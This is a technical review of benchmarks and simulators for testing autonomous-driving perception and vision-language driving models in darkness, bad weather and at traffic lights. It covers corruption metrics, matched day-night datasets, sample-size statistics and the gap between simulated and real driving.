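The models can often recognise a damaged image if asked. In DriveBench, LLaVA-1.5 7B correctly named the type of weather or lighting damage 69.7 per cent of the time, but it still answered "going ahead" to driving questions whatever the damage. Mentioning the darkness in the question lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 13 points. Xie and colleagues found that models given such reminders more often replied that they could not tell, which lowers their test scores but may be safer when driving.

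Yan and colleagues built ObsDriveBench to test this kind of judgement. It has over 13,000 questions about real drives, including drives in fog, rain and snow and at night. Some questions are about how clearly a given sensor can observe an object, and others are about what the car should do.

| Question | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| How visible is this object to the camera? | 48.8% | 63.8% |
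| Which object or area is the main risk? | 53.3% | 68.3% |
| What is the safe fallback action? | 92.2% | 99.8% |

A model could score almost perfectly on the fallback action by always choosing the most cautious option, so the almost perfect scores are less reassuring than they look. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have had an advantage, because Yan and colleagues used it to refine the questions and visibility labels before people checked them.

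The benchmark's main results do not separate day from night. In an additional test on real night images from another dataset, Qwen2.5-VL 7B answered 64.2 per cent of questions correctly from the camera alone and 73.0 per cent when lidar was added. The gain suggests that the camera images lacked information the model could use, but the test has no daytime score for comparison.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the strongest models in these tests, but OpenAI and Google have since released newer generations. DriveBench's models date from 2024 or earlier, so its scores are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do. The results for small models are more current, because Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Alpamayo 1.5 all came out in 2026. A car that cannot wait for a remote data centre to respond needs a model of about that size.

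### Reading and obeying traffic lights

Some driving models write out their reasoning before they choose a path, so researchers can check whether they identify the colour of a traffic light correctly. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026) tested this with three models in the CARLA simulator, in clear weather. The table covers the last ten metres before the light. The final column is the product of the other two, so it is approximate.

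| Model | Light | Mentions the light | Colour right, if mentioned | Mentions it with the right colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | Red | 85.5% | 54.0% | 46% |
| ORION | Green | 92.8% | 70.4% | 65% |
| Alpamayo R1 | Red | 74.8% | 72.1% | 54% |
| Alpamayo R1 | Green | 71.3% | 93.8% | 67% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Red | 88.5% | 87.3% | 77% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Green | 77.5% | 95.6% | 74% |

ORION identified a red light as green nearly half the time at close range, although its training data came from the same simulator. The Alpamayo models were trained on data from real roads, so the simulator's unfamiliar graphics may have lowered their scores. Even so, 87 per cent is poor for a large red light in good weather. The map-based ATLAS system did far better, but in a different test on real streets.

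If a model names the wrong colour in its written reasoning, the error matters only if that reasoning affects the driving. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether it does by replacing the text while keeping the camera images the same. ORION braked more when the text was just the word "depicts" repeated over and over than when it was a text ORION had itself written before braking. Its stated reasons therefore do not reliably explain why it brakes.

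Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, a false report of a car ahead made it cover 20 metres less than usual in 5.9 seconds. Without false text, it stopped for pedestrians and for a car blocking the lane in every trial. When the text falsely reported that the road was clear, it still always stopped for the car, but it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four.

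Alpamayo followed the text over the camera when the obstacle was small in the image. A distant traffic light is smaller still, so Alpamayo could plausibly follow a misread light colour in its text too, but Nguyen and colleagues did not insert false light colours. They also caution that the unfamiliar graphics probably made Alpamayo rely more on its text than it would on real roads.

One remedy is to train the model explicitly on traffic lights. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) adds outputs for the traffic-light state and the stop line, and gives more weight to the rare moments when a car brakes or sets off. With these changes, the share of planned paths that overran the stop line at red fell from 7.3 to 6.8 per cent, but the share that stopped wrongly at green rose from 3.2 to 3.9 per cent.

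*Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) gives a language-model driver a separate recogniser for lights and signs. Developers can then test on its own how well the recogniser identifies colours at night and in glare, but they still have to check that the driving model acts on the recogniser's output.

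## What must an image benchmark contain to show real transfer?

Researchers test robustness to light and weather with three kinds of images. Corruption benchmarks add artificial damage, such as noise or fog, to clean images. This damage is easy to produce and exactly repeatable, but it may not resemble what a camera records on a dark road. Other datasets contain real images from night drives or bad weather, which avoids this problem, but these images usually differ from the clean ones in more than the light. Matched tests use photographs of the same place in different light. These photographs isolate the effect of the light, but they are hard to collect and therefore rare.

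### Artificial damage and its scores

Most corruption benchmarks follow the design of *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which applied 15 kinds of corruption to ordinary photographs, each at five strengths. Three kinds add noise and four add blur. Four imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness, and the other four are digital faults such as low contrast and heavy compression. The original labels still apply, as they do for the altered photographs in *TigAug*.

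For each kind of damage, they add up a classifier's error rates at the five strengths and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

corruption error = sum of the model's errors / sum of AlexNet's errors

Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest kinds of damage from dominating the average. But a model can get a good corruption error just by being more accurate on clean images. A second formula therefore counts only the errors that the damage adds:

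relative corruption error = sum of (model's error − its clean error) / sum of (AlexNet's error − its clean error)

Suppose AlexNet's error rate is 40 per cent on clean images and averages 70 per cent on damaged ones, while a newer network's rates are 20 and 52 per cent. The newer network's corruption error is 52/70, or 74 per cent, because it makes fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged images. Its relative corruption error is 32/30, or 107 per cent, because damage raises its error rate by 32 percentage points and AlexNet's by 30. The published results are similar. ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9 per cent against AlexNet's 43.5, a mean corruption error of 76.7 per cent and a relative one of 105.0 per cent.

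Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) adapted the method to detection in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. They divide a detector's average score over all kinds and strengths of damage by its clean score, which gives the share of performance it retains. They trained the same detector on ordinary photographs from COCO and on copies repainted in the styles of paintings:

| Training images | Clean score | Score with damage | Share retained |
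|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.3% | 18.2% | 50.2% |
| Repainted | 21.5% | 14.1% | 65.6% |

The detector trained on ordinary photographs retains a smaller share of its score on damaged images but still scores higher on them. A high retained share may just mean that a detector scored low on undamaged images, so a benchmark should report both scores and the retained share.

Averaging scores over strengths can also hide the point at which a model fails. *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested four detectors and found that their scores dropped sharply between dusk and night. The most robust detector retained 98 per cent of its clean score at dusk but only 37 per cent in severe darkness, where the weakest retained 28 per cent. A program that brightened the images helped two detectors at night but made all four worse at dusk, by 16 to 31 per cent.

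The same approach works for occlusion. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, present Occluded nuScenes, a version of a well-known driving dataset that simulates dirt, water, scratches and a thin haze on the camera lens. An opacity setting of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 controls the strength of the dirt and water. The haze depends on the size of a blur filter, and the scratches come from a collection of patterns of varying severity.

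Equal increases in an obstruction's setting do not always damage the image by equal amounts. Kumar and colleagues measured how much each obstruction reduced an image's structural similarity to the original, on a scale where identical images score 1. Raising the opacity of the water from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the reduction only from 0.28 to 0.29, but raising it to 0.3 increased the reduction to 0.45. Dirt at the same three settings caused reductions of 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88.

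Kumar and colleagues tested three driving models, which lost 14 to 28 per cent of their scores. Each model performed a different task, so the losses cannot be used to rank them. The published results do not break the losses down by type or strength of obstruction. The researchers kept all the original labels, so a model is still penalised for missing an object that dirt hides completely. They note that artificial occlusions only approximate real ones.

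### Real images in bad conditions

ACDC, the test set for several earlier results, consists of 4,006 labelled street images from Switzerland, split about equally between fog, night, rain and snow. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded only one of these conditions at a time and kept only the parts of each drive where it was intense.

They drove every route again by day in clear weather. A program used the GPS readings to match each adverse image with a clear one from nearly the same spot. It matched whole routes at once, because choosing the nearest point for each image separately can produce wrong matches where a route loops back on itself. The pairs show the same buildings from roughly the same viewpoint, but the traffic differs.

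The clear images mainly help with labelling. Annotators first labelled each adverse image on its own and left blank anything they could not identify with certainty, such as a dark area beside the road. They then used the clear image and the original video to fill in what they could and correct mistakes. A mask records every pixel whose label changed between the two stages, which marks the regions that people could not identify reliably from the adverse image alone.

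The ordinary mIoU score includes these regions, so a model can raise its score by guessing well. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore added a score that also uses the model's confidence. Pixels with confidence below a threshold are treated as unknown, which counts as right inside the masked regions and wrong elsewhere. The score is averaged over many thresholds. At night, a network called DeepLabv3+ scored 59.2 per cent with full confidence assigned to every pixel and 59.1 per cent with its own confidence values. It would have scored 67.1 per cent with the mask itself as its confidence. Its own confidence therefore did not help identify the regions that people could not read.

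Models trained on Cityscapes' clear daytime images do badly on ACDC's night images, and their ranking is misleading too. The table gives night mIoU for four networks.

| Network | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2 | 30.1% | 45.3% |
| RefineNet | 29.0% | 55.5% |
| DeepLabv3+ | 25.0% | 60.9% |
| HRNet | 20.6% | 65.3% |

The order is exactly reversed. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that powerful networks such as HRNet, which scores 80.4 per cent on Cityscapes, overfit to that dataset. When they trained HRNet on both Cityscapes and ACDC, it scored 81.2 per cent on Cityscapes and 74.8 per cent over all of ACDC, so training on images of bad conditions did not make it worse by day.

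Real images are useful only if their labels are correct. Sakaridis and colleagues point out that BDD100K's annotators labelled night images the same way as daytime ones, and that the resulting pixel labels contain severe errors. Some of the low BDD100K night scores reported earlier may therefore be due partly to these errors and not only to the models.

### The same street by day and by night

In *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired day and night images taken no more than 5 centimetres apart. They used a closed test field in China, where they could leave parked cars in the same positions and control the street lamps. A person first drove each route at about 9 miles an hour. The car then repeated the route by itself, once by day and once by night, using lidar and a detailed map to work out its position. A program paired the images, and people removed pairs in which something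 had moved, leaving 9,538 pairs.

A detector pretrained on COCO scored 31.6 per cent (mAP50) at finding cars in the night images. After further training on daytime images from the test field, its score fell to 16.6 per cent. Unfamiliar roads cannot explain the low score, because the further training used the same roads. The detector had probably become too specialised in their daytime appearance. Wang and colleagues do not report a daytime score for the same pairs, so they miss the most direct use of matched images, which is to measure how much darkness lowers the score.

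When a program trained on the pairs first brightened the night images, the second detector's score rose to 55.0 per cent. However, the team split each recorded sequence at random into training and test images, so the program's training images showed the same parked cars from almost the same positions as the test images. On night images from public roads, the same kind of program raised a camera-only 3D detector's average precision from 13.4 to 14.8 per cent. This small gain is a reason for caution about the first result, although the task was different and the program brightened only one of the six camera views.

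Matching also makes a test more sensitive. Suppose a classifier reads 290 of 300 traffic lights correctly by day and 280 at night. If the two sets show different lights, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time if darkness had no effect. If they show the same lights, only those whose result changed matter. If the classifier read 12 correctly only by day and 2 correctly only at night, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about 1.3 per cent of the time.

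Traffic lights are harder to match than parked cars because they change. A light that was green at noon may be red in the night image, and comparing the two would mix the effect of darkness with the effect of the signal's colour. Testers could set the signal to the same state for both drives on a closed test field, but on public roads they would have to wait for the signal to match or compare only the image pairs in which it does.

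### Does artificial darkness predict real darkness?

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested many pixel-labelling models trained on Cityscapes. They scored the models on artificially damaged Cityscapes images and on ACDC, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that the scores lie on a straight rising line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

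| Artificial damage | Real images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 kinds | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that artificial damage is a reliable substitute for real conditions when comparing models. The last row doesn't support this conclusion for lighting, because a correlation of 0.270 means the brightness scores account for only about 7 per cent of the variation in the night scores. Even the overall correlation shows only that models which do well on one test tend to do well on the other, not how high a given model will score at night.

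The brightness test is also a strange substitute for night, because the standard program makes the images lighter. Agnihotri and colleagues did not test artificial darkening on its own, so the weak correlation is not evidence against it.

Michaelis and colleagues tested whether a training method that helps detectors on artificially corrupted images also helps on real night images. They trained one set of detectors on Cityscapes for the corruption test and another on BDD100K's daytime images for the night test.

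| Training images | Share retained, damaged Cityscapes | Share retained, real night | Night score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.4% | 71.7% | 21.5% |
| Repainted | 51.5% | 70.0% | 16.8% |
| Both | 47.4% | 75.0% | 22.5% |

Repainting gave the largest gain on artificial damage but made the detector worse at night. Training on both kinds of images helped in both tests, although the gain at night was only 1 point. A developer who chose a detector by the share of performance retained under artificial damage would have picked the worst of the three for night driving.

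Darkening an image works better when it imitates the sensor. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) converted raw sensor data back into the number of electrons in each pixel. They then darkened the scene by randomly removing electrons instead of dividing every value by the same number.

The difference matters because darkening an image does not reproduce the shot noise of low light. A pixel that catches 1,000 electrons typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000. Dividing its value by 100 gives the equivalent of 10 electrons, varying by about 0.3. A pixel that actually catches 10 electrons varies by about 3, so the darkened image has about a tenth of the noise it should have.

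Pais and colleagues compared a detector's scores on real people in low light with its scores on artificially darkened people of the same size, in three runs of 500 pairs. With realistic noise added, the difference in average scores was small enough to be chance. Darkening without this noise was consistently less accurate. This is the best evidence that artificial darkness can predict performance in real darkness, but it comes from one detector and one camera. The method also dims the whole scene evenly, so it adds no headlamps, glare or clipped signals.

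The method also showed that the real test images contained too few dimly lit people to establish how well the detector works in low light. The detector looked robust because it performed about equally well at every light level in those images, but fewer than 100 of the people in them averaged under 100 electrons per pixel. When Pais and colleagues darkened images of 500 well-lit people step by step without raising the camera's gain, the detector's mAP fell from about 30 per cent at 1,000 electrons to 10 per cent or less at 10 electrons, and it found nobody below 3.5 electrons.

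Studies of ordinary image classification support using artificial damage cautiously. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that no artificial change correlated highly with all the natural ones it tested. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of artificial damage predict the effects of natural changes much better than others. For traffic lights, a useful selection would include sensor noise, clipping before the colour processing, and scattered light, since real cameras produce all three.

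### What a convincing test needs

A test of transfer needs places and conditions that were absent from the model's training data. ACDC takes its training, validation and test images from separate areas across all four conditions, so a junction in the foggy training images cannot reappear in the night test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 kinds of image damage used for testing, because doing so can overstate a model's robustness, as it may have in *TigAug*. They supply four other kinds for checking settings during development.

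Researchers must also choose those settings without using the test images. Bai and colleagues compared four sizes for one component of their model on BDD100K and Mapillary, the same datasets on which they report their results. The size they chose beat the best earlier method by 1.07 points on average. The other three would have beaten it by only 0.07 to 0.52 points, so at least half of the lead depends on a choice made with the test data. The drawn-image study similarly used target images to adjust the size of its boxes. ACDC makes such tuning harder by keeping its test labels private.

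A baseline trained on labelled real images from the target conditions shows how much room for improvement a method leaves. Sakaridis and colleagues tested eight methods that adapt a Cityscapes model to ACDC using unlabelled images. The best raised mIoU from 38.0 to 45.7 per cent, but the same network scored 47.1 per cent after training on just 100 labelled ACDC images and 55.3 per cent with all 1,600.

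A benchmark should report results separately for each colour and condition. For traffic lights, the clearest format is a table of counts for each condition, with the true state in the rows and the reported state in the columns, plus a column for missed lights. This would show whether a model reports red lights as yellow at night or misses them. As ACDC's masks suggest, annotators could also take the true state of a clipped lamp from neighbouring video frames and mark the lamp as unreadable in the single image, so that the test does not credit lucky guesses.

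None of the main street datasets in this section can supply that table.

| Dataset | Darkness | Test places kept separate | Same scene in both lights | State of traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged Cityscapes | Artificial | Yes | Yes | Not labelled |
| ACDC | Real | Yes | Roughly, with different traffic | Not labelled |
| DarkDriving | Real | No | Yes, to a few centimetres | Not labelled |

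### How many yellow lights are enough?

A benchmark must be large enough to include enough examples of rare cases. Huang and colleagues list imbalanced data as a recurring fault in the 78 street-scene datasets they surveyed. Yellow lights at night are especially rare because both yellow lights and night images are uncommon. ACDC's test set has 500 night images. If each showed one traffic light and 3 per cent of the lights were yellow, the set would contain 15 yellow lights.

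Suppose a classifier reads every yellow light in a test correctly. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors on *n* independent lights is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest error rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Yellow lights, all read correctly | Error rate could still be as high as |
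|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | just under 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A perfect score on 300 night-time yellow lights shows only that a classifier's error rate is probably below 1 per cent. Supporting the same claim takes 473 lights if the classifier makes one error, and 628 if it makes two. A 300-light test that allows no errors would also probably fail a good classifier, because one with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of getting all 300 right.

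The lights must also be independent examples, and successive video frames are not. At 15 frames a second, a three-second yellow phase gives 45 images of the same lamp in the same light, so 300 such images come from about seven phases. If each phase counts as one case, a perfect score is still consistent with a true error rate of 35 per cent.

Phases at the same junction are not fully independent either, because the signal, background and street lamps stay the same. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases per junction and *r* is the correlation between results at the same junction. With 300 phases from 30 junctions and a correlation of 0.3, the test is equivalent to about 81 independent cases, and a perfect score puts an upper bound of about 3.6 per cent on the error rate. It is therefore better to include more junctions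 than to record more phases at a few.

Collecting 300 separate yellow phases at night would take roughly 2,100 approaches to traffic signals. This assumes that a signal is in view for ten seconds on each approach and shows yellow for three seconds in every 90, so about one approach in seven includes some yellow. Each further condition, such as a low sun or heavy rain, would require roughly another 2,100 approaches.

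## When does a simulated drive predict a real one?

An image benchmark measures what a system recognises, but stopping in time also depends on when the system recognises an obstacle and how the car responds. Provoking failures on real roads is slow and dangerous, so developers do most of this testing in simulators. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and in the matching real one.

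### Recorded drives and closed loops

In an open-loop test, the system receives images recorded on an earlier drive and outputs what it would do, such as a path for the next four seconds. Its output doesn't affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the system's commands move the car, which changes the next camera image.

Suppose a system steers slightly too far left, adding 5 centimetres to the car's distance from the lane centre at every step. An open-loop test returns the car to the recorded path for each image, so it measures an error of 5 centimetres however the system responds to being off-centre. In a closed loop, the result depends on that response. If the system corrects half of the existing offset at each step, the car settles 10 centimetres from the centre. If it steers badly from the unfamiliar off-centre view, so that the existing offset also grows by a tenth at each step,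 the car is almost 3 metres off after 20 steps.

The outcome of a drive depends on the scene as well as the feedback. Suppose poor light makes a detector recognise a stationary car 0.3 seconds late. At 50 km/h, the approaching vehicle travels 4.2 metres during the delay and another 16.1 metres while braking hard at 6 m/s². If the stationary car is visible from 60 metres away, the delay only reduces the spare distance from about 44 metres to 40. If a truck hides the car until it is 18 metres away, a system without the delay stops with 2 metres to spare, but one with the delay hits the car at about 19 km/h. A detection score would include the same few missed frames in both drives.

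In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published scores for systems tested both on recorded data (open-loop) and in the CARLA simulator (closed-loop). For seven systems, they compared the open-loop path error with the closed-loop driving score. A perfect predictor would give a rank correlation of −1, because less error should mean better driving. They report −0.36, but the scores they list give about −0.14. Path error was a poor predictor by either figure. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score.

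A better-designed open-loop score helps predict closed-loop performance. The NAVSIM benchmark checks each planned path for collisions, leaving the road and progress along the route. Across eight systems, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score. The rankings still differed in places. For example, SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth in the closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. The closed-loop scores also came from a simulator, so the correlation doesn't show how well NAVSIM predicts driving on real roads.

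### False confidence and false alarms

A simulated test can miss failures that occur in reality, or produce failures that don't occur in reality. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call the first false confidence and the second false alarms. A false alarm wastes engineers' time and may lead them to reject a good system. False confidence is usually worse, because the fault is still there when the system drives on the road.

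The overall rate of agreement can hide both errors. Suppose testers run 100 scenarios in a simulator and again with a real car:

| | Real car passes | Real car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car passes | 80 | 6 (false confidence) |
| Simulated car fails | 10 (false alarms) | 4 |

The simulated and real drives had the same result in 84 of the 100 scenarios. The simulator missed 6 of the 10 real failures, and 10 of the 14 failures it predicted were false alarms. A simulator that passed every scenario would have matched the real result in 90 of them without detecting any failures.

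Comparisons between simulators have the same weakness. *SimFusion* (2026) ran scenarios in two simulators of different fidelity. The simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware, and 62.3 per cent for another, FrenetiX. Most of these matching results were passes, and both simulators produced a failure in only 1.7 per cent of all scenarios. They disagreed mainly in dangerous situations.

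### What 235 studies measured

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues searched 4,195 publications and found 235 peer-reviewed studies that measure the reality gap in driving tests or try to reduce it. Of these, 179 try to reduce it, often by making the simulated sensor data or traffic more realistic. The table shows what the studies compared. A study can appear in more than one row.

| Kind of measurement | Studies |
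|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception, such as detection accuracy | 107 |
| The driving system's behaviour, such as its speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies combine at least two of these four kinds, nine combine at least three, and three combine all four. Just eight report how often the system passed or failed, or how often a person had to take over.

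This matters because a difference between simulated and real images may change how the system drives, which may in turn change the test result. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues point out that each of these steps needs its own evidence. Better images can leave the driving unchanged, while a small timing error can reverse the result when the car has barely enough room to brake, as with the truck in the earlier example. Even the 61 studies may not cover both steps, because a study can measure images and collisions without testing whether one affects the other. The mapping could not establish how many cover both.

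Realistic lighting in a simulator depends heavily on how well it models the camera, since flare, clipping and flicker arise there. Only six of the studies in the mapping use a physical camera model to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, compared with 14 that model lidar. The mapping excludes unpublished company work, which may include more camera models. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) surveyed people who work on driving systems, and about half of the follow-up responses warned that simulators may miss real conditions such as changes in lighting and sensor noise.

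### Four ways to test the same small car

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran matching tests in four ways:

- **Software simulation:** the simulator supplies the sensor data and moves a virtual car.
- **Vehicle-in-the-loop:** a real car moves, but its driving software receives simulated sensor data.
- **Mixed reality:** a real car uses its real sensors, and a program adds virtual objects to their output.
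- **Real driving:** the car, the track and the obstacles are all real.

The car was a small-scale model with a camera and a short-range depth sensor, and it drove on two simple indoor tracks. The team tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that steered directly from camera images and was trained on real laps of the first track. The other was a modular system that located obstacles with the depth sensor and planned a path around them. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

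| Test | System | Real | Software simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy obstacles | Camera network | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy obstacles | Modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard obstacles | Camera network | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard obstacles | Modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Camera network | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
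| Unfamiliar room | Modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

Software simulation was right in the three rows where neither the real car nor the simulated one had trouble. It was wrong in the other three, predicting failures that did not occur in one and missing real failures in two. With the hard obstacles, it reversed the ranking of the two systems. A developer who relied on it would have chosen the modular system, which failed half of its real runs, over the camera network, which failed none. Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026) call such a reversal a "performance flip" in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*.

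To find the cause, the team gave the modular system the obstacles' true positions instead of its own detections. The system then passed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation. The gap between the simulated and real paths shrank from 1.37 metres to 0.25, measured by the Fréchet distance (roughly the shortest leash that could join two walkers who each follow one path without turning back). Sensing errors therefore caused the real failures, which did not appear in simulation because the simulated sensor data were too clean. The virtual car also moved inaccurately, travelling about 30 per cent further than the real one on the same throttle commands, but this did not change the pass-or-fail results.

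The number of runs is small. If the simulator and the real car had the same failure rate, a split as uneven as 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time, and one as uneven as 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 less than 1 per cent of the time. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco note that their simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap. A full-size car on a public road could have quite different failure rates.

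None of the tests deliberately varied the lighting or included a traffic light. The unfamiliar room had a different floor colour, background and track, so its effect cannot be attributed to lighting. Mixed-reality images contain whatever light is in front of the real camera, so testing night driving still requires driving at night.

### Streets rebuilt from recordings

Another way to get realistic images is to rebuild a real street from a recording, usually with Gaussian splatting. A program works out where the camera was for each image, then fills the space with small translucent blobs. Each blob has a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing angle. To draw a view, the program sorts the blobs by distance and blends them from front to back. A red blob with 60 per cent opacity in front of a solid grey wall gives a pixel that is 60 per cent red and 40 per cent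 grey. Training adjusts the blobs until the drawn views match the recorded images.

The simulated car can then leave the recorded path, and the program draws what its camera would see from the new position. *SymDrive* (2025) notes that simulators of this kind often lose image quality at new viewpoints and when someone edits the traffic. A system that drifts off course may therefore be reacting partly to flaws in the images.

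*DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) removes moving objects from driving recordings, rebuilds the empty street, and adds vehicles from a library of 20 models. These vehicles can react to the car under test. A fixed formula adjusts each vehicle's colours to match the blobs around it, because a car photographed in sunshine would otherwise look wrong in a dark street.

They then gave the driving system UniAD real images and rebuilt images of the same scenes, in an open-loop test.

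| Images | Average path error | Shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.76 m | 3.5 s |
| DecoupleGS | 0.82 m | 3.3 s |
| HUGSIM | 0.94 m | 2.8 s |
| OASim | 1.02 m | 2.9 s |
| RealEngine | 1.15 m | 2.4 s |

DecoupleGS came closest to the real images, with UniAD's path error only 8 per cent higher. But similar average errors do not prove that UniAD planned the same paths. In the same scene, one plan could be 0.8 metres too far left and the other 0.8 metres too far right, and both would have the same error. Measuring the distance between the two plans for each scene would show whether they match.

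The closed-loop results are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues give no driving score for real drives of the same routes. The score was 0.884 in their simulator, DecoupleGS, compared with 0.748 in OASim and 0.682 in RealEngine. They count the higher score in DecoupleGS's favour, but it could equally mean that the simulator is too easy and gives false confidence.

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated closed-loop drives with real drives of a full-size Volkswagen on a 450-metre residential street in Munich. The tool builds the road from OpenStreetMap, finds the parked cars in the recording and places copies of them in the CARLA simulator. CARLA moves the car, while a Gaussian-splatting model of the street supplies the camera images. A neural network used these images to steer the car at a fixed 20 km/h.

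| | Real street | Rebuilt images | Ordinary CARLA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of route completed | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |
| Path outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67.3% | – |

The rebuilt images removed the false alarms that ordinary CARLA images produced. However, the car spent two-thirds of the rebuilt drive outside the driving corridor, by about half a metre on average, and the Fréchet distance between its path and the real one was 2.22 metres. The verdicts matched because this street had enough room for the difference, but the same half metre could have caused a collision next to a row of badly parked cars.

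The real car never failed in this test, so the result says nothing about false confidence.

### Did these tests change the light or the signals?

DecoupleGS varies lighting only together with traffic and driver behaviour. Its easiest scenarios have one to three other vehicles in clear daylight. Its hardest have more than 15, with night or blinding glare and drivers who brake suddenly or swerve. UniAD's driving score fell from 0.725 in the easiest scenarios to 0.195 in the hardest, but because these conditions changed together, it is impossible to tell how much of the fall is due to the light. The real recordings include dusk and night, but the comparison between real and rebuilt images does not separate them from daytime. Jannussi and colleagues report no change of lighting. Neither study reports a test in which a traffic light changed colour.

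Both changes are difficult in a rebuilt street. The blobs store the colours the camera recorded, which include the effects of sunlight and shadows at that hour. The formula in DecoupleGS relights the added vehicles but not the street, and Li and colleagues say it may not handle reflections and cast shadows well. A red lamp that clipped to yellow in the recording would probably stay yellow in the rebuilt street, even at a shorter simulated exposure. To turn the signal green, someone would have to replace the lamp's blobs and, at night, its glow and its reflection on a wet road.

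Ordinary simulators can change the lighting while keeping everything else the same. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) tests closed-loop driving separately in clear weather, fog, night and low sun, and fails any run in which the car drifts more than 3 feet off course. A steering model trained only in clear conditions stayed almost exactly on course in those conditions but could not handle the others. *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor* (2026) compares five laps of a virtual racetrack at noon, 18:00 and 22:00. Neither set of drives has a real-world counterpart, so these results show that simulated darkness can make a system fail, but not that real darkness would make it fail in the same places.

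*Making the World React Realistically* runs each of 288 scenarios twice, once with brake lights and turn signals on the other vehicles and once without, and keeps everything else the same. For the driving model Alpamayo 1.5, the lamps altered the front camera images in 36 per cent of the scenarios. Testers could use the same method for traffic lights by running a junction with the signal red, yellow and green, and checking whether the car's behaviour changes as it should.

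### What a validation study should report

The basic evidence is a paired run, in which the same driving software is tested on the same scenario in the simulator and on a real track, with the same rule for passing. Such studies are feasible. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) chose test cases in simulation and repeated them with a real autonomous vehicle at an industrial test site.

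If testers repeat only the simulated failures on the track, they will find false alarms but miss scenarios that the system passes in simulation and fails in reality. They also need to repeat some of the simulated passes, especially the narrow ones. Studies should report easy scenarios separately, because these raise the agreement rate without testing much.

Each test also needs several runs. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) ran one simulated scenario five times with identical settings and got two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2, because the physics calculation diverged after a collision. Real runs also vary, and if a real car fails a test half the time, as the modular system did with the hard obstacles, even a perfect simulator will match a single real run only half the time. Testers can measure how often two real runs agree, which is the most agreement they can expect from a simulator.

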